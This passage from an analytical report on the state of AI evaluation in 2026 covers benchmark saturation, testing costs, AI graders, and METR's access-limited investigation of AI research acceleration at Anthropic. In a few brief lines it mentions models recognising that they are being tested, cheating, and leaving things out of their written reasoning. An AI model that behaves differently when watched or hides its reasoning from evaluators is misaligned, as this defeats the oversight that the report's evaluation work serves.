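| How does it behave in use? | Monitor real conversations, replay real tasks and investigate incidents | Records of conversations and of agents' actions | The developer, and companies that build products on the model |
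| What does it do to people over time? | Run randomised trials that last for months, with later follow-ups | Participants' wellbeing or opinions, and how they used the model | Researchers hold the first, developers the second |
| What does it do to an economy or institution? | Compare jobs, firms or schools that AI affects to different degrees | Employment, pay and output, and who used AI for what | Payroll companies, employers and statistical agencies hold the first, developers part of the second |

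An ordinary benchmark can fully answer only the first question. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It covers tests that software grades automatically, and leaves out tests of agents and propensities, expert assessments, uplift studies and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It suggests using automated tests alongside these other methods.

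The first two questions need different test conditions. The guide recommends scoring every model's answers the same way, but allows testers to adapt the prompts and settings to each model when they want to know the most it can do. The two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 reflect this difference.

Even careful testing may not reveal the most a model can do. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that a test before release can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities if the model improves with practice, though models have so far shown little sign of this on Epoch's board-game test. The effect of longer thinking is also uncertain. Experiments tend to find gains that are logarithmic at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount. If each increase added 10 points, a model that scored 40% with a million tokens would score 60% with 100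 million. A tester who could run only the million-token test would have to guess whether the trend continued.

Often nobody holds all the data needed to answer the last two questions. A developer can see that someone talks to a chatbot for three hours a day but not whether they have stopped seeing their friends. Payroll records show that a firm hired fewer graduates but not whether it used AI instead. Researchers running a trial can solve the first problem by asking participants to share their conversations. The second requires linking employers' records with developers' records, or surveying the firms.

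### Progress since Anthropic's 2024 call

Anthropic's 2024 request for new tests is a useful checklist because it covered far more than academic questions. The following roughly compares what Anthropic asked for with the tests available in late 2026.

| Area | State of the tests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Usable, though older tests are exhausted | Models solve isolated puzzles too easily without token limits, but Astra solved only 86 of Irregular's 226 more realistic challenges |
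| Biological weapons | Partly exhausted | Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on at least two of four question tests, and the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 |
| Autonomy and AI research | Automated tests mostly exhausted | Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of Anthropic's tests, and METR's newer tasks need human judgement |
| Social manipulation | Usable but slow | Experiments can compare AI with skilled human persuaders, but take months |
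| Misalignment | Available, but hard to interpret | Models often recognise that they are in a test |
| Advanced science | Closed questions nearly exhausted in mathematics | Astra solved almost all of FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| Harmful outputs and refusals | Usable for comparing models | A high refusal rate doesn't show that a persistent attacker will fail |
| Performance in many languages | Patchy | Some languages and dialects have good local tests, but results in one say little about another |
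| Societal impacts | Little | Bias tests are narrow, and benchmarks can't measure dependence or job losses |
| Trials with thousands of participants | Little for dangerous skills | The largest biology trial had 153 participants |
| Software for building and running tests | Usable | Packages such as Inspect and Moonshot include many public benchmarks |

The exhausted tests are mostly ones that a program can mark. The areas with few tests need many participants, long follow-up or private records.

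Anthropic also wanted safety tests to meet a demanding standard, under which experts should be able to conclude from a high score that the model could cause a major incident, according to AIwire's *Anthropic Pushes for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (2024). In practice, high scores often gave experts no reason for concern. OpenAI's assessment of Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system came close to this standard, while a multiple-choice test about hacking would be much less convincing.

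It is hard to say how much the 2024 programme contributed to any of this, because there appears to be no public list of what it funded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names recipients, but for a separate fund of more than $10 million supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors.

Anthropic has since started narrower programmes, including an August 2026 offer of $5 million for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. ICTworks reports that most grants will be between $500,000 and $1.5 million, that recipients must publish their tests as open source, and that Anthropic can't veto or delay their findings. These terms answer some of the doubts about the 2024 call, which left unclear how the company would share the results.

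Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* calls for long conversations in which a risk builds up gradually, and for tests that penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers. These would be much better than single questions, but tests with simulated users still can't measure what happens to a person over months of use, which may remain the largest gap.

Research on economic effects has received smaller grants. Anthropic offered up to $50,000 per project, which could pay someone to analyse existing records but not to run a large trial. In the four-week chatbot trial by OpenAI and MIT, paying the almost 1,000 participants could alone have cost nearly $100,000.

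### What the main proposals recommend

None of the four main proposals for improving evaluation covers all five questions in the first table. The most general, *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, is a guest post that doesn't represent the OECD's official views. It recommends balancing common standards with local needs, testing throughout a system's life, training qualified examiners, adapting tests to each organisation's role, and involving many countries and groups in their design. The advice is sensible and extends to what happens after release, but the post includes no budget or timetable and doesn't say which methods to use.

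The US standards agency, NIST, has been more specific about a smaller part of the problem. In January 2026 it published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the notice announcing the draft, NIST acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that, according to the draft, they are best suited to structured tasks with checkable answers that stay stable over time. The draft asks testers to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, report the uncertainty, and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

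Akhtar and colleagues focus on keeping benchmarks useful for ranking the best models. They recommend larger or harder tests, regular updates, published uncertainty estimates, and rules for when to revise or retire a test. Epoch AI starts from what people want to know, such as whether AI can do a whole job, carry out AI research or come up with new ideas. It expects more use of repeated case studies in place of traditional benchmarks, such as a study of a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. All nine of its questions concern capabilities and their economic effects, so they don't cover whether a model deceives its users or makes them dependent.

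The proposals agree that a score needs a stated purpose or an estimate of its uncertainty, and that a benchmark that was useful two years ago may not be useful now. They differ on whether tests should stay the same. Stable questions let researchers compare this year's models with last year's, but they also become easier for developers to optimise for. Replacing some questions at a time is a reasonable compromise. If researchers replace 100 of a test's 500 questions each year, models tested a year apart will still have 400 questions in common. After five years none of the original questions would be left, so researchers would have to link each edition to the next, as Epoch's capabilities index links different benchmarks.

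There is a similar tension between common and customised tests. The OECD post argues that standardised tests would make it cheaper for companies to operate in several countries. But according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), another NIST draft helps organisations build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital should test models on its own kind of records, but if every hospital uses a different test, a developer can't learn which of its models is generally safest. A shared set of questions with a local section would serve both purposes, provided testers report the two scores separately.

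Testers also disagree about how often to repeat each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers consider repetition essential for measuring reliability, and used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. If one agent always succeeds on the same 70 of 100 tasks and another has a 70% chance on every task, both average 70%. Over five runs, however, the first succeeds every time on 70 tasks and the second on only about 17. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but would have to check all of the second agent's work.

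The Princeton researchers also want testers to record how serious each failure is, because an accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one mistake each. They found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call these results preliminary, and the models they tested are now old, but the distinction between reliability and accuracy is just as important for newer agents.

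### What larger and longer tests cost

Akhtar and colleagues advise making tests larger, which is cheap with short questions and very expensive with long tasks. The METR researcher estimated that human baselines on 50 tasks of 32 hours each would cost more than $1 million, which implies a rate of at least $310 an hour.

Fifty tasks would still be a blunt instrument. If two models score around 50% and their results are independent, the smallest gap that clears the usual 95% standard is

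gap = 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks. Halving the gap takes four times as many tasks.

| Number of 32-hour tasks | Smallest clear gap between two models | Hours for two human baselines per task | Minimum cost at $310 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 3,200 | $1 million |
| 200 | 10 points | 12,800 | $4 million |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 64,000 | $20 million |

In practice the gap would be somewhat smaller, because both models attempt the same tasks. Better statistics can also help. NIST reports that a generalised linear mixed model, which it demonstrated with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But collecting the human timings could take longer, because some people will fail or give up. If a third of attempts fail and take as long as the successful ones, getting two successful timings per task would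 take 4,800 hours instead of 3,200.

Testers need human baselines to estimate a time horizon or compare a model with a professional, but a company can choose the better of two models without knowing how long a person would take. Leaving out the baselines would make the 50-task test far cheaper for comparing models.

For open-ended work, marking eventually takes more time than the baselines, because the test builder collects baselines once but has to mark new results for every model. Suppose an expert needs two hours to judge each result of a 32-hour task. Marking five runs of each of fifty tasks would take 500 hours per model. After seven models, the marking would have taken 3,500 hours, more than the baselines took.

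*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions facing European executives, relied on experts to judge the answers and considers this the best way to assess models on open-ended work. But it had ideal answers from experts for only 33 of its 413 questions. It also acknowledges that different experts would give different scores, and that adding newer models becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. Eventually, a fair comparison would require repeating the whole study.

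### Whether experts are the scarce input

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that expert judgement, rather than computing power, limits how good tests can be. Their model gives each question a value for telling the best models apart:

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* measures, from 0 to 1, how far leaks or deliberate optimisation have exposed the question. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty matches ability, so questions that are much too easy or too hard contribute little. A question with *z* at 0.5 loses half its value.

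As *c* rises, test builders have to keep replacing questions with harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions require rarer experts, so the cost of each new question rises faster and faster. They also argue that private companies will spend too little on tests, because competitors, regulators and the public benefit from a good test without paying for it. If a test builder receives only a fifth of the benefit, it will stop investing when the next dollar would still produce $5 of benefit to society. Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments should help pay for tests.

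The argument for public funding is strong even if the cost of a good benchmark question doesn't rise as models improve. The evidence that it does rise comes from the pay of more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium people earned over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests difficult judgement is scarce. But many of these tasks weren't benchmark questions, and pay differences between tasks don't show that costs rise as models improve.

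The premium is also small compared with the increase in working time. For someone who normally earns $150 an hour, 28 percentage points adds $42 an hour, while moving from one-hour to 32-hour tasks multiplies the hours by 32. The shortage may cause delays more than it raises pay, since a surgeon or senior programmer may be unwilling to take a month off at any plausible rate.

A question can also be hard for models without needing a rare expert. People with no special training can solve the games in ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness. Contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun get harder as each contestant improves on the last, without anyone writing a new question. Esposito and Zhang's assumption fits medicine, law and advanced mathematics better than these tests. It has some support from Akhtar and colleagues, who found that tests curated by experts were less saturated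 than others of similar age.

Esposito and Zhang want test builders to hide the current questions but publish how they choose and check them. In the formula, hiding the questions keeps *z* low but doesn't stop *c* from rising. That fits Akhtar and colleagues' limited evidence that private tests saturate much like public ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new US government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that work with images. The programme should produce more trustworthy scores, but its questions will also need replacing.

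### Having AI write and grade tests

If AI could write and mark good tests, the shortage of experts would matter much less. AI already helps find mistakes, as it did in the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro.

Writing new tests is harder to automate. A program can create some difficult questions with known answers, for example by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking a model to find them, but few important abilities can be tested this way. A model that can't diagnose an unusual illness, for instance, can't be trusted to write the answer key for a question about it. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation so far among fully AI-generated or otherwise synthetic benchmarks, but these were too new to show whether they will last. METR got mixed results when it asked models to design evaluations, which is another reason for caution.

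AI grading is already common, and its errors can be corrected if experts mark a sample of the same answers. Suppose an AI grader accepts 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, the grader will report a success rate of 57.5%. Someone who knows the grader's error rates can recover the true figure:

(57.5% − 20%) / (95% − 20%) = 50%

But the correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose it accepts 35% of a second model's bad answers, perhaps because that model writes more persuasively. If half of this model's answers are good, as with the first model, the grader will report 65%, and the same correction will give 60%. The second model would then appear 10 points better, even though the two are equal. To prevent this, experts need to mark a sample of answers from every new model.

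Official guidance is consistent with this. The International Network advises testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance adds that testers should report how closely the two agree and consider using a different model as the grader, because it is circular for a model to grade itself or a related model. *EuroExec* tried only one leading model as a judge, and left open whether correcting for AI judges' biases would make their assessments more accurate.

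AI grading can therefore reduce the amount of expert work without eliminating it. In the 50-task example, if experts marked 50 of each model's 250 results and an AI marked the rest, the expert time would fall from 500 hours to 100. A sample that small would leave considerable uncertainty about the grader's errors, so it would be better suited to ranking models roughly than to deciding whether one is dangerous. The International Network also warns that automatic marking can influence what people decide to test.

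## Who does the testing, with what access and under what rules

Developers choose most of the tests for their own models, run them and decide which results to publish. They benefit from good results, since high capability scores attract customers and reassuring safety results let them release models on time.

This can distort what the public learns even when every published statement is defensible. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from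 one of the indicators in it. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Hiring outside evaluators removes only part of a developer's conflict of interest, because the right to veto a report can matter as much as who pays for it. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of five outside evaluators has an independent 20% chance of missing this. A developer who hires one of them has a 20% chance of getting a clean report, but a developer who hires all five and can suppress any report has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report to publish.

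METR is funded by donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, takes no payment for its evaluations, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens. An evaluator in this position could still worry about losing access after a harsh report. METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low.

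Only developers have the unreleased models and the internal records, and only they have enough money for some large tests, though donors and governments could pay for many others. But a developer can supply models, data and computing power and still let someone else choose the evaluator and decide what to publish.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What the evaluator still can't find out |
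|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How a released model compares with others, and a minimum for what it can do | Whether a refusal hides an ability, or anything about unreleased models |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How well the safeguards would stop an attacker |
| Records of the model's reasoning | Whether the model cheated or suspected a test, if it wrote this down | Anything the model left out of its written reasoning |
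| Internal data and staff | How the company uses its models, and whether its public claims match its records | Whatever the company withholds, and whether other companies are similar |

A wrong answer from a model without its safeguards is better evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability than a refusal from the public version. Testers also need the version with safeguards to find out whether the safeguards work.

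*METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (backlist) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read records of the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public report.

Testing a model can't answer every question about the company that built it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR tried to assess the claims that the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and that AI had already done so during the model's development. Good results on research tasks would support the first claim. The second is about Anthropic's past progress, so an evaluator needs the company's records to check it.

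Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests, though METR approved the final text. METR didn't try to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, so the summary doesn't certify compliance.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. The findings are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

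METR's staff saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, counts of code changes, and figures on computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, according to thezvi. They also interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main evidence that METR could publish came from benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

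METR then combined this with evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had previously considered a large acceleration unlikely, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Team members still disagreed with one another after seeing the evidence.

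The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks with checkable answers, on which models may be improving fastest. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate had been 18 points a year on the index instead of 15, the rise to 29 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration instead of 1.9-fold. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

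METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly helped researchers rather than doing research on its own.

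Those employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company would not necessarily be moving 12 times faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of staff work and five of waiting for training runs. If the staff become 12 times faster, the project still takes about 5.4 weeks, which is less than twice as fast.

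METR also looked for limits that might soon slow Anthropic down. It found no evidence that a lack of computing power, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it learned more.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

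The scores of unreleased models are especially important for judging whether progress has sped up. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump and a faster rate lead to very different forecasts. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year, a one-time gain of 14 would make it rise by 29 points that year and 15 the next, while a doubled rate would make it rise by about 29 points in both years. METR's case for a faster rate relies on models that finished training between July and October 2026, which outsiders can't test.

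Outsiders also can't examine most of the reasoning behind METR's 80% figure or its conclusion about future limits. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about.

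A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full report in November. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused the request because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, answered the same day that the committee could receive the report in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's concerns are a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a weaker reason to keep it from everyone outside the company. A confidential reader with technical advisers could check whether the evidence supports the conclusions without revealing it to competitors.

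Anthropic's conflict of interest in this case could bias its account in either direction. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public later in November. Fast progress may appeal to investors, but it may also bring calls for regulation. Outsiders therefore can't correct for the conflict by simply raising or lowering the estimate.

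### Did Anthropic's own reports disagree?

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration. Six weeks later, METR reported a roughly twofold acceleration. The two findings measure slightly different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card reported an acceleration of at least 1.5-fold. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's estimate from the index was higher, at 1.9, because its data included newer, unreleased models. All the figures fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. A recent doubling may also not have lasted long enough to count as sustained.

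METR compared Anthropic's current rate of progress with its past rate, whatever the cause of the change. Anthropic's August report, according to Benzinga (2026), instead compared the current rate with what it would be without AI. The two comparisons give different results with METR's own figures. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2) rather than twice as fast. This rough calculation ignores any help from AI before October 2025.

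These differences don't fully excuse the August report. METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the company's early warning threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic had admitted it was less sure of its assessment, partly because its task-based tests were becoming saturated. The threshold was a factor of two and the best estimate was 1.97, so the choice of data and definition could determine whether the company had crossed it.

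### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, while METR's investigation was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down and committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. McCandlish says the investigation of research speed began well before this arrangement and is separate from it.

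The terms of METR's work with Anthropic varied greatly during 2026:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Opus 5.5, September | The model, for ten business days | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part |
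| Investigation of research speed, November | Internal data, unreleased models' scores and staff | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, from October | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | No prior approval, but limited redactions |

A company with a right to veto doesn't necessarily use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. But if a company blocks a review entirely, the public may never learn that it existed.

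The embedded team's terms are a clear improvement because Anthropic can no longer block publication of an unfavourable assessment. The company can still redact material such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, and much will depend on how it interprets these exceptions. If "certain details" included whatever makes research faster, a future report on this subject could have as many gaps as the November one.

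Embedded evaluators could also check things that a short test can't reveal, such as whether a company ran a test repeatedly and published only the best result. Their independence may suffer if they come to rely on the goodwill of the people they work beside, so rotating the staff and using more than one organisation would help. They can publish a warning but have no power to stop a release, so someone else has to act on the warning.

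### Duties in law and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act already requires some developers to test their models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also consider benchmark results when deciding whether to place a model in this category.

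Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", and to try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. The article calls for better tests as well as more of them, since a saturated exam does not reflect the state of the art. But standardising methods can conflict with keeping them up to date. Agreeing on a standard may take years, while scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from under a third to nearly 100% in less than one.

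The Act does not by itself require every such developer to hire outside evaluators, but it lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission could use these powers to check a developer's results without an invitation from the developer.

The EU's code of practice is more specific about the quality of tests. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They promise to run scientifically rigorous tests, make a serious effort to bring out a model's full ability, and give their testers enough access and time. They also promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar in safety to one already assessed or they search for an evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could become important if experts remain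 scarce.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on the evaluators. An early version of SB 813 proposed that the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and offered developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. This would have encouraged developers to get tested, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, since any certificate would give the same protection. AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. A register can expose dishonest auditors, but it doesn't prevent an honest one from running a test that no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones.

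The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could make it harder for a company to ignore its own procedures, but they would improve the tests only if the auditor examined whether the tests support the company's conclusions. For example, an auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had run BBQ, a bias benchmark, would have accepted the bias score of zero that came from models that weren't answering the questions.

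Future laws may need measurements that nobody can yet make precisely. According to White's letter, Amodei has proposed legislation with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. If the limit were twice the historical rate of progress, METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would leave it unclear whether Anthropic had broken the law, even though METR had 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff.
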